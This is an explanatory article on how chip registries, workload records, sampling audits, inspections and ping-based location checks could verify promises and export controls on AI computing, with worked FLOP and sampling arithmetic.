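# Registries, records and reporting systems for verifying AI compute commitments

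## How records help to check a promise about AI computing

Governments and companies make promises about the computing behind artificial intelligence. An exporter promises that a shipment of chips will stay in the country named on its license, and a developer promises to notify a regulator before it trains a model above a certain size. Two rival states might one day promise each other not to train such a model at all. An outsider cannot tell by looking at a data center whether its owner is keeping any of these promises, so checking them depends heavily on databases of chips, logs of the jobs the chips ran, filings with an authority, and ways to verify these records. Some of these measures are already law, but many have only been proposed.

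### Chips, compute and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor built for large AI workloads, such as Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers use these chips for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which a finished model answers requests. "Compute" means both the chips and the amount of calculation they perform. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point arithmetic operations, and the speed of a chip is measured in FLOP per second.

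Simple arithmetic connects the two:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running

Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database that still counts the world's chips in "H100-equivalents". An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second at its peak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that training commonly reaches about half of a chip's theoretical peak. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days, and one of 10^26 FLOP in about 117 days.

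The first of those figures has legal weight. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the European Commission. Lawmakers chose compute because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is a rough proxy. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, warns that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened, partly because newer models gain much of their skill from extra computing when they answer.

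Compute is also much easier to count than anything else that goes into a model, and this advantage matters more for record-keeping. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the standard explanation. Large clusters of chips need big buildings, cooling plant and a great deal of power, so they are easy to detect. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time. The chips have published specifications, and anyone with access can count them. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree. Once a file gets out, people can copy it with almost no effort. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict a single encryption algorithm, RSA.

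Records that start at the factory are also easier to keep because only a few firms make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the process needs.

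Baker and colleagues compare several inputs to AI computing and conclude that chips can be accounted for with the least intrusion, because they are specialized and bulky. Accounting for electricity would be more intrusive. Data centers use a lot of it, but everyone else uses it too, so inspectors would have to examine many innocent businesses.

### What turns a record into evidence

Records, reports, declarations and registries are easy to confuse. A record is an entry that somebody keeps, such as a line in an operator's system showing that a job started at 9:14 on 512 chips. The keeper may never share it. A report is information that the keeper sends to someone else, often because the law requires it. A declaration is a statement by a company or state about its own chips, facilities or computing work, for which it can be held to account. A registry is a database of entries from many parties.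 A chip registry, for example, links each chip's identifier to an owner and a location.

Verification is the gathering of evidence that shows, with stated confidence, whether a declaration is true and a rule was kept. It involves a declaring party, whose conduct is under scrutiny, and a checking party, who must be convinced. (Much of the literature borrows "prover" and "verifier" from computer security.)

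A record is only an interested party's claim until independent evidence supports it. The company that would gain from an oversized training run usually writes the log. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, notes that several jurisdictions already require developers to report on their own systems, but that outside checks are still needed. More records from the same source don't remove that need, because a log, a quarterly summary of the log and a signed declaration based on the summary all repeat the same claim. A government registry has the same weakness if the owners fill it in and nobody inspects the chips. Stronger evidence comes from sources that the declaring party does not control, such as the manufacturer's shipping list, the utility's meter readings or an employee's testimony.

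### One promise, followed through

Suppose a company runs a data center with 10,000 H100s and promises not to use more than 10^26 FLOP to train any model there. The case is invented, but the methods for checking the promise are close to those in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which outlines how states could check limits on training. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors halting the race to build more powerful AI.

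The checker first has to know which chips are in the building. Each one needs an identifier that is hard to copy onto another chip, or the company could show an inspector the same thousand chips at two sites. The checker also needs to know the model of the chips as well as the number, since faster chips would shorten the 117 days.

Next, a chip registry records who holds the chips. Many developers rent their computing, so a checker who has only the owner's name may find a company that rents the chips out rather than the developer using them. Epoch AI keeps separate estimates of who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them.

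Suppose the company's workload log then shows one training run on 6,000 chips for 30 days, with the other 4,000 chips idle all year. By the formula above, that run comes to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, far below the ceiling. The company reports this figure, and according to its own records it has kept its promise.

Reporting works better when two parties must do it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud provider confirms the notice before granting access to the chips. A false report would then require both firms to take part. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which compares this kind of oversight with bank supervision, points out that computing on a company's own premises passes through no intermediary. The company in this example owns its data center,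 so there is no cloud provider to contradict its reports.

So the checker turns to other evidence, such as the utility's power readings. Koopmanschap and Barten put the continuous draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts. If the readings stay near that level all year, the company needs to explain the 4,000 "idle" chips. At the usual rate, those chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a little over 290 days, so the gap in the log is big enough to hide the run the company promised not to do. But a meter on the whole building also counts cooling and networking, so it would miss a much smaller gap.

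A cleverer company would account for all its chips by overstating how long a declared run took, for example by logging 60 days for work that took 30. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that checkers look for declared jobs that seem needlessly slow, as well as for excess power use. Checkers could also re-run a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust and see whether the results match, an option MIRI also describes.

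A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, since it could come from a faulty meter or a badly kept log. The responses that Baker and colleagues list start with a request for clarification and then a focused investigation of the suspect site. Later steps include more intrusive methods, a temporary shutdown of the chips and partial penalties. Baker and colleagues draw on the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and sometimes responds to a discrepancy by having the whole physical inventory recounted. A recount is slow and expensive, which gives an operator a good reason to keep accurate records. Records also help to establish who is to blame. If a cloud provider has a duty to report suspicious customers and fails to report one, the missing report is evidence against the provider.

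The agency that finds a violation need not be the one that punishes it. The IAEA refers apparent breaches to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. AI proposals often include little detail on how to respond to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis at detection.

### Declared and undeclared computing

The company could also have kept to the exact wording of its promise and trained the model somewhere else. Baker and colleagues built their framework to close such gaps. They started from an IAEA distinction between correct declarations (what they state is true) and complete declarations (they leave nothing out), and derived four tasks from it.

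| Task | What records supply | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses took place as declared (1.A) | Workload logs, training code and data, saved model states | Re-runs of samples on trusted hardware; readings from chips or network cables |
| Declared uses comply with the rule (1.B) | The figures or files that the rule concerns | Tests of the model, where the rule concerns its behavior |
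| Known data centers have no large unreported uses (2.A) | Chip counts and running hours, against which the logged jobs must add up | Power and network measurements; staff interviews |
| No large data centers or chip stocks are hidden (2.B) | Production, sales and transfer records that reveal missing chips | Inspections, satellite images, intelligence, whistleblowers |

If all four hold, no large-scale computing can have broken the rule. "Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The framework does not cover smaller uses, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computer owners.

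A cheater needs only one way to avoid detection, so the system is about as strong as its weakest task. If a checker would catch 90 percent of violations on three tasks but only 20 percent on the fourth, a sensible cheater would choose the fourth, and the system's real detection rate would be about 20 percent. Baker and colleagues add that a cheater might also spread small violations over several tasks, which this simple rule ignores.

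Not every promise requires all four tasks. A cap on how many chips a company may own doesn't limit how it uses them, so the checker needs only a declaration of ownership and a search for hidden stocks. The single-building promise above requires the first three tasks and only a small part of the fourth, namely assurance that the building has no concealed room with more chips. A search for hidden chips becomes unavoidable when the promise covers everything a company or country does.

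Records work best for 2.A, where the task is to check whether the totals for chips, hours and jobs agree. For a ceiling on training size, 1.B is also simple arithmetic once the log has proved accurate. Hidden stocks are harder to check, because a company that conceals a data center will not log what happens in it. Records can still reveal that chips are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report, from Epoch AI's data, that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company. They estimate that much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred data centers of the size in the example. But the total is itself an estimate, because chip companies do not consistently disclose exact sales. In most of Epoch AI's sales estimates, the top of the range is about twice the bottom, and an error close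 to that size in the total could hide a stock of a million chips.

Finding the missing chips requires a physical search. Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 percent of the total, though it was looking only for large ones and a government could do better. Satellite images work well for sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, where the cooling equipment makes the building recognizable. At 1,000, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if hidden sites are not found, a system of checks covers only the computing that its owners choose to disclose.

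They also say records can help most here by registering every new chip at the factory and keeping it registered. Nobody could then add to a hidden stock, and the search would only have to be done once, for chips made before the registry began. This is a strong argument for starting a registry early. Most research has focused on other problems. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed concentrate on monitoring known facilities, and newer technical work such as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which adopts the same four-part scheme, excludes undeclared chips from its scope.

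### Domestic regulators and rival states

A domestic regulator with the right statute can order a company to keep records, demand copies and fine it for lying. It can also compel the company's suppliers, landlord and power utility to provide evidence, and they hold much of the independent evidence. MIRI says some of the tools designed for treaties would be excessive for domestic regulation, since companies tend to be less adversarial than rival states and less willing to break the law.

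One state cannot compel another to open its records, so access has to be negotiated first. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), states without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty undertake to accept inspections "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded" with the agency, and the agency's document on inspectors' rights of access binds a state only once an agreement incorporates it. An AI treaty would likewise have to settle which records each side keeps, who may read them and what an inspector may touch. The other government may also be helping its companies to cheat, in which case its utility's meter readings are no longer independent.

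Baker and colleagues judge that lists of who owns which chips are much less sensitive than records of how the chips are used, which can contain a developer's model weights and algorithms, so the lists should be easier for states to share. Ownership lists could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Checking records of use would probably require technology that lets an inspector test them without reading them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think states could verify compliance with rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building special monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides trust.

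Export controls bind the seller under domestic law, but the chips and their user are abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) groups the checks this requires by whether they establish where the chips are, who has them or what they are used for. It argues that methods tried out in export enforcement could later help verify an international agreement.

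## What a chip registry records and how it is kept current

Registering chips at the factory helps only if someone keeps the entries accurate for years, as the chips go into servers, change owners, break down and are scrapped. No government is publicly known to run a registry that does this. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) knew of no central tracking of AI chips beyond public estimates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, still lists registries among those that need more engineering before they can be deployed.

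The closest thing the United States has to a mandate is a bill, the Chip Security Act. It was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defense bill in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). As drafted, it would require a way to track where advanced chips are, through inspections, company attestations or location signals. A registry could use that information, but location data alone does not show who owns a chip.

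The closest existing equivalent to a chip registry is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls. Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (firms that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool then covered just over 100,000 GPUs, or about half a percent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count.

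### What goes into an entry

The simplest chip registry needs two fields. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a "chip owner directory" that links each chip's unique ID to its owner. Scher and Thiergart add the chip's location. A registry also meant to help catch smugglers and estimate training compute needs about six fields: identifier, model, owner, site, intended location and status.

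The site is the building where the chip sits now, and the intended location is the place named on the export license or sales contract. If a chip licensed for Malaysia has a site somewhere else, the entry shows the mismatch. Status shows whether the chip is in stock, in service, under repair, missing or destroyed, so that a checker doesn't count chips that no longer work as computing power.

A chip registry depends on being able to identify each chip. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, which an inspector can read both electronically and on the part itself. But Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are not robust against an adversary. A stronger identifier is a secret cryptographic key inside the chip, which lets the chip prove its identity without revealing the key. H100s have such a key, though Scher and Thiergart suspect that a capable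 state could extract it and have other hardware impersonate the chip. Another candidate is a physical unclonable function, a way of fingerprinting an individual device. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* offers it as a preliminary idea and leaves open how to add any identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. Two years later, the April 2026 taxonomy reported that the technique still needed research on its security and feasibility.

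### One chip, from factory to scrap

The table follows an invented chip through seven events, under an invented rule that gives people 14 days to report each one.

| Event | Happened | Recorded | Who reports | What changes in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | March 3, year 1 | March 4, year 1 | Packaging plant | Entry opens with identifier, model and first owner; status "in stock" |
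| Installation in a server | April 20, year 1 | April 22, year 1 | Server maker | Board and server numbers |
| Sale | May 12, year 1 | May 15, year 1 | Seller and buyer | Owner, site, intended location; status "in service" |
| Move | February 8, year 3 | February 20, year 3 | Owner | Site |
| Repair | September 3, year 3 | September 5, year 3 | Repair shop | Status; new server number if the chip goes back into a different machine |
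| Resale | June 10, year 5 | August 2, year 5 | Seller and buyer | Owner, site, intended location |
| Destruction | November 14, year 7 | November 15, year 7 | Recycler | Status "destroyed"; the entry closes but stays on file |

In Shavit's design, the owner directory records a chip when it reaches its final owner. Before that, a fabrication plant produces a wafer holding many chips and sends it elsewhere to be cut and packaged. Shavit points out that the plants doing this later work are less concentrated than the fabrication plants, so the wafers, and then the chips cut from them, need secure transport at every step. If any go missing, the most recent holder is responsible.

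The resale in year 5 shows why each event needs two dates. The chip left its first owner on June 10, but nobody reported the sale until August 2, 53 days later. Suppose an inspector visits the first owner on July 1, while the registry still lists the chip there, and reports it missing. If the registry later stored only the sale date, the inspector would seem to have made a mistake, because the chip would be listed as already sold. If it stored only the recording date, the first owner would seem to have lost a chip it still owned on July 1. Both dates together show that the owner had sold the chip and that the report came 39 days late.

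Database designers call records bitemporal when they store both the date an event happened and the date it was entered. Such records let a checker reconstruct where the chips were on a given day and what the registry showed that day, which may differ. They also expose suspicious patterns, such as an owner's sales reports always arriving the week after an inspection notice. This works only if the registry enters each correction as a new line and leaves the old one in place.

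Repairs are easy to overlook. When a faulty board goes back to the manufacturer, the customer gets a replacement, and months later the repaired original can end up in another customer's server. Unless someone reports each step, the registry will list a chip at a site it has left and miss one that has arrived. Owners have the most to gain from faking a chip's destruction, because a working chip that is believed to be scrap is no longer tracked. Shavit proposes that the verifier investigate whenever one owner reports a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

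### Who reports, and to whom

Four proposals describe in some detail how to run a registry. Shavit's directory is part of a larger scheme for monitoring training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes an international registry. Before the 2024 US election, the research organization Convergence Analysis designed one for the US government. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) makes a registry the first phase of a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries that reject oversight of advanced AI would lose access to the best chips.

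| Design | Who reports | Who holds the data | What triggers an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Each holder in the supply chain, then the owner | A directory that all parties trust, with no operator named | Delivery to the final owner, then resale or damage |
| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Producers, sellers and resellers | An international ledger that auditors can examine, with no operator named | Transfer |
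| Convergence Analysis | Chip vendors, then the companies that transfer chips | BIS | Manufacture and transfer |
| Belfield | Producers, sellers and resellers, starting with as few as six companies | The United States and its allies | Transfers, from fabrication to destruction |

A change of owner is the natural trigger for updating a registry, since a sale already generates an invoice. But a registry that updates only then would miss a company shipping 5,000 chips from its data center in Virginia to its own data center abroad. Such shipments may be the main thing an export control is meant to restrict, so owners need a separate duty to report moves.

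Sellers' reports have a different advantage, since they come from someone other than the party whose chips are in question. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which owners and data-center operators register the chips. This gives better information on location, but owners and operators also have the most reason to leave something out. If the buyer and seller both report each sale, neither can hide it alone.

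Convergence Analysis expected the first half of its plan, recording first sales, to be fairly easy. Nvidia and AMD held more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, and most other designers rented out their chips through the cloud instead of selling them, so the government could start with two or three vendors. Following chips after the first sale is harder. US law has precedents for making American organizations report transfers of sensitive goods, such as defense articles, but none for making one foreign company report a sale to another. The US government would have to greatly expand its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad, and threaten to cut off companies that failed to report. Convergence Analysis expected substantial pushback from US allies.

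Belfield proposes phases to make the registry easier to start. In the first, reports would come from at least Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, all of which can easily track their own hardware. The list omits AMD and all resellers, though a chip is presumably more likely to go missing at a small reseller than at Microsoft. The second phase adds a chain of custody, in which the latest recorded holder is responsible for a diverted chip. A company that sells a chip therefore stays responsible for it until it reports the sale, which gives it a reason to report promptly. Random audits would test the entries. Belfield thinks auditors could leave most chips and sellers unchecked, since a frontier training run would need so many chips that a random check would probably find some of them.

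### Which chips count, and who is exempt

A chip registry needs a definition of which chips it covers, because a registry of every processor would be impossible to run and would include everyone's phone. Scher and Thiergart use the definition in US export controls, which depends on a chip's total performance, its performance density (performance relative to the chip's size) or whether the seller markets it for data centers. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. For an H100, that is about 2,000 × 8, or 16,000. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than one percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

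Shavit would exempt individuals from the monitoring scheme, provided they hold only a small fraction of the chips. This spares researchers and hobbyists, while the big data-center operators who buy most of the chips are better able to handle the paperwork. But a cheater could avoid reporting by dividing a large holding into small ones. If anyone with fewer than 100 chips is exempt, 102 shell companies can assemble a 10,000-chip cluster without reporting it. The chips need not be in one building. Scher and Thiergart expect improvements in distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, to make covert runs across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each more feasible, and conclude that checkers may have to monitor fairly small data centers. A reasonable compromise is to exempt small buyers from filing reports but still make sellers record every chip they sell to them, so that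 a hundred new companies with 99 chips each would at least be visible in the registry.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a second list, of data centers that have no AI chips but could later house them. They give a possible cutoff of one megawatt of power draw, enough for about 1,000 H100s. Thousands or tens of thousands of sites would qualify, and most of them have nothing to do with AI.

The registry also needs a rule for whether each entry represents a chip or a server. Companies mostly buy AI chips in servers, commonly eight to a machine, so 10,000 H100s could be 1,250 server entries instead of 10,000 chip entries. But a server entry would not show whether a technician had replaced any of the chips. An entry for each chip, with the board and server numbers as fields, stays accurate through repairs and resales. It takes more work to maintain, though much of the extra work is automatic if the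 server can read its chips' serial numbers. Belfield would allow the registry to start by logging transfers and extend it to individual chips later. The registry could then start sooner, but the chips in every early shipment would have to be identified later.

### The chips already sold

In 2023, Shavit wrote that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. Companies have now sold more than 20 million.

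To register chips already sold, a regulator could start with the manufacturers' sales records, ask each first buyer what became of the chips, and repeat the question with each later owner for as long as the chips could be traced. Scher and Thiergart expect that strong political will, new laws and the small number of producers could bring a "significant fraction" of existing chips into the system. For the rest, they look to intelligence work and whistleblowers. Belfield would make access to new chips conditional on accepting oversight. Sellers could also make it conditional on registering old chips, which would give buyers a reason to declare them. Entries for old chips would need their own status, such as "declared, not yet checked", and many would lack a reliable date for the original sale.

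Some chips will stay missing, and they limit what the registry can rule out. Shavit calls this a lower bound on the size of training run that the system can verifiably detect. At the half-of-peak rate used earlier, 10,000 unregistered H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If one cheater could have that many, even a perfect registry of all the other chips cannot rule out a violation of a 10^26 FLOP limit.

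Shavit expects the problem to shrink as newer chips make the old ones less important. Belfield likewise argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they soon go out of date. This reasoning is convincing for a company competing at the frontier, which would fall far behind on last decade's hardware, but much less so for a treaty with a fixed ceiling. Ten thousand old H100s can still do the same number of calculations for as long as they keep working, and better algorithms will let them train a more capable model with those calculations. Such a treaty would therefore need a serious search for old chips, while an export-control registry might be able to wait for them to become obsolete.

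### How soon a registry could work

Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip ownership and location as highly feasible and estimate that it would take less than a year to design and implement, assuming political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. They estimate one to three years for secure chip identities, so a registry built in the first year would rely on serial numbers that a state could fake. It could still help track companies that are careless or mildly dishonest, but it would need frequent physical inspections to work against a hostile government.

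The April 2026 taxonomy rates registries "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. The rating is based on a review of published work, and where sources disagreed the taxonomy used the more cautious view. The main reason it gives for optimism is that fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips at the required level in 2023. That number comes from Shavit, who took it from a Wikipedia list. Even if it is right, having so few factories mostly helps with the first entries in a chip's record. It makes chips easy to count as they leave the factory, but does little to help anyone track later sales, such as when a bankrupt cloud company sells its servers to a broker. The taxonomy also warns that chipmaking is becoming less concentrated, which may make even the initial count harder.

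Neither rating covers the law. Convergence Analysis thought a president could order BIS to set up a registry immediately, but that the agency lacked the money to enforce one without help from Congress.

### Objections

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which proposes the registry, also raises a privacy objection to it: a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a list of who owns computing power. The paper responds that governments already track people across borders and many ordinary transactions. For example, an American business must notify the tax authorities when it receives more than $10,000 in cash in a single transaction. Limiting the registry to certain chips, or to large quantities of them, would keep most private individuals out of it. This would protect hobbyists, but it would do less for a university or newspaper that buys a few hundred chips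 in a country where the government dislikes it.

Companies also have commercial reasons to object. A complete registry would show when and where a company is building a large cluster, so a leak would be valuable to its rivals. Baker and colleagues think states could share ownership lists more easily than records of use, but companies might be less willing to let competitors see those lists.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Newsroom America reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced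 that it would require Fleet Intelligence for some foreign customers, which makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend, at least for location.

Convergence Analysis expected a registry to do little harm to innovation, because registering a chip doesn't restrict how anyone uses it. But it also counted it as a benefit that a registry would make later restrictions easier, including limits on how much computing power an organization may have. People who oppose such limits have a good reason to oppose the registry, even if registering chips takes little work.

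## Testing registry entries against the chips themselves

A registry entry is a claim that a particular chip is in a particular building. Inspectors can test these claims by picking serial numbers from the registry and asking to see the chips, which reveals missing chips, or by picking chips from the racks and looking them up, which reveals unregistered ones. Export enforcement depends mostly on the first check, since a smuggled chip is missing from the rack where it should be.

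*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they know which chips to expect, so they need a good list. Without one, they can still notice obvious discrepancies, such as a building too small to hold the chips that supposedly went there.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors cannot physically examine millions of chips, so they would draw a random sample. If a fraction f of the entries is false, each draw has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a true entry. The chance that all n draws do so is (1 − f)^n, which makes the chance of finding at least one false entry about

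1 − (1 − f)^n

The table applies this to a registry of one million chips.

| Share of entries that are false | False entries | Chance of finding at least one with 300 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |

As a rule of thumb, an auditor needs 3/f random draws for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, where f is the fraction of registered chips that are missing. For a given f, the size of the registry barely matters. Three hundred draws are as likely to expose a 1 percent fraud among 20 million chips as among 50,000, even though the larger fraud involves 200,000 chips. But a fixed number of missing chips takes more draws to find in a larger registry. Ten thousand missing H100s are 1 percent of a million-chip registry, and 300 draws would probably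 reveal the loss. They are only 0.05 percent of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world, so a global registry would need about 6,000 draws. An auditor should therefore decide the smallest hidden stock that would matter and calculate the sample size from that.

The formula assumes that the test always exposes a false entry. If a false entry passes half the time and 1 percent of entries are fraudulent, a sample of 300 has about a 78 percent chance of catching at least one, instead of 95 percent. The formula also doesn't distinguish fraud from innocent errors, which will account for many false entries. If owners have 14 days to report a move, some chips will always be somewhere other than where the registry lists them. If honest delays make 1 percent of entries out of date, a sample of 300 will turn up about three mismatches even with no smuggling, and someone has to investigate each one.

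Chips are also grouped in data centers, which makes a truly random sample expensive to inspect. Suppose a million chips are spread evenly over 500 data centers, and all 10,000 false entries belong to five of them. If inspectors visit 20 randomly chosen sites and check 300 chips at each, they will check 6,000 chips but have only about a 19 percent chance of finding a false entry. A random sample of just 300 chips from the whole registry would give them a 95 percent chance, but they would have to visit more than 200 data centers to check it.

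### On-site inspection

For an inspection visit, the registry has to supply a current list of the serial numbers of the chips in the building. BIS generally doesn't have such a list. It holds license applications and export filings, which show how many chips companies have shipped to a customer over time, and its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The exception is for data centers that BIS approves in advance under one of its programs, which must keep these logs and report twice a year.

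*Near-Term Verification Methods* describes how an inspection visit would work. The company first sends its export license, serial-number list, rack map, shipping records and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors. During the visit, the inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the racks and the company's equipment database, and take photographs stamped with the time and place. They then file a report listing the chips they verified, any discrepancies and the company's explanations.

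A matching serial number does not prove that a machine is the one in the registry. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore check their guides' credentials, examine the labels for tampering and make sure the machines run. A better test is to verify a powered-on chip's identity using its built-in cryptographic key. That takes longer, so *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests using serial numbers to screen and keys to confirm.

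Even a perfect inspection covers only one building on one day. The chips could be moved the following week, and inspectors learn nothing about undeclared buildings. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where its early reliance on routine inspections of facilities contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear-weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began weighing a much broader range of information about each state.

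### Video inspection

Inspectors can watch a live video feed instead of travelling to the site. The registry supplies the same list as for a visit, and staff show the racks, labels and serial numbers on camera.

The cameras can be fixed or carried. Fixed cameras suit continuous monitoring, and the IAEA already uses them in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material. Each camera would hold a cryptographic certificate to identify the source of its pictures, and would be in view of another camera, which would record anyone tampering with it. In a walkthrough, an employee carries the camera while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

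The main worry is that a cheater could fake the video convincingly. Software can now generate video in real time, and a certificate proves which camera took the pictures but not that the servers in front of it are genuine. Unpredictable instructions and laser scanners that detect movement around the racks make a fake harder to sustain, because the cheater would have to fool several systems at once. *Near-Term Verification Methods* rates both kinds of video check as medium in effectiveness and a physical visit as high. Video checks make more sense for following up on an earlier visit or a warning sign than as the only check on a large site.

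### Random return requests

A checker can also have owners send in their chips instead of inspecting them on site. BIS would draw serial numbers at random from a central registry and tell each owner to submit that exact chip, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. The owner would ship it by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where trained staff would examine it and return it. The short deadline would make it harder to fetch a chip from another country in time.

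This solves the problem of the 200 buildings, since 300 requests take inspectors about the same effort wherever the chips are. It also makes keeping only some of the chips much less useful to an owner who wants to cheat. An owner who has sold 900 of 1,000 chips can still show a visitor the other 100, but has only a one-in-ten chance of still having the chip named in a request.

Data centers routinely remove chips from working servers. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, a million chips would need about 4,500 replacements a year, so even an audit of 3,000 chips would cause less disruption than ordinary breakdowns. BIS could also lend owners a spare chip while theirs was away.

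The registry matters more here than in any other check, because a request has to reach the chip's current owner. If a foreign company has resold the chip without telling anyone, the request goes to the wrong firm. *Near-Term Verification Methods* doubts that every country would help BIS register resales. Someone might also move a genuine chip's identifier onto another chip, or send in a replica, so embassy staff would need training, equipment and secure storage. The paper suggests starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

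### Ping-based location checks

A ping-based check uses the time that a signal takes to reach a chip and return. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

maximum distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

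Suppose the registry gives a chip's intended location as Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server there gets a signed reply from the chip in 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within about 500 kilometers of the server, too close to be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometers away at its nearest point. In practice the chip is probably much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A reply that took 25 milliseconds would only put the chip within 2,500 kilometers. That circle includes part of southern China as well as most of Southeast Asia, so the result would not rule out China.

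The test can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but never that it is far from one. For this reason, a regulator should require the owner to prove that the chip is close to its intended location, so that a slow signal counts as a failed check. If the regulator instead had to prove that a chip was in China, the owner would have a good defense, because slowing a signal down is easy. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends combining delay measurements with a central chip registry. It also concludes that these checks need only new software and would be fairly cheap. They are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

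*Near-Term Verification Methods*, which IAPS also published, uses the earlier paper's cost estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

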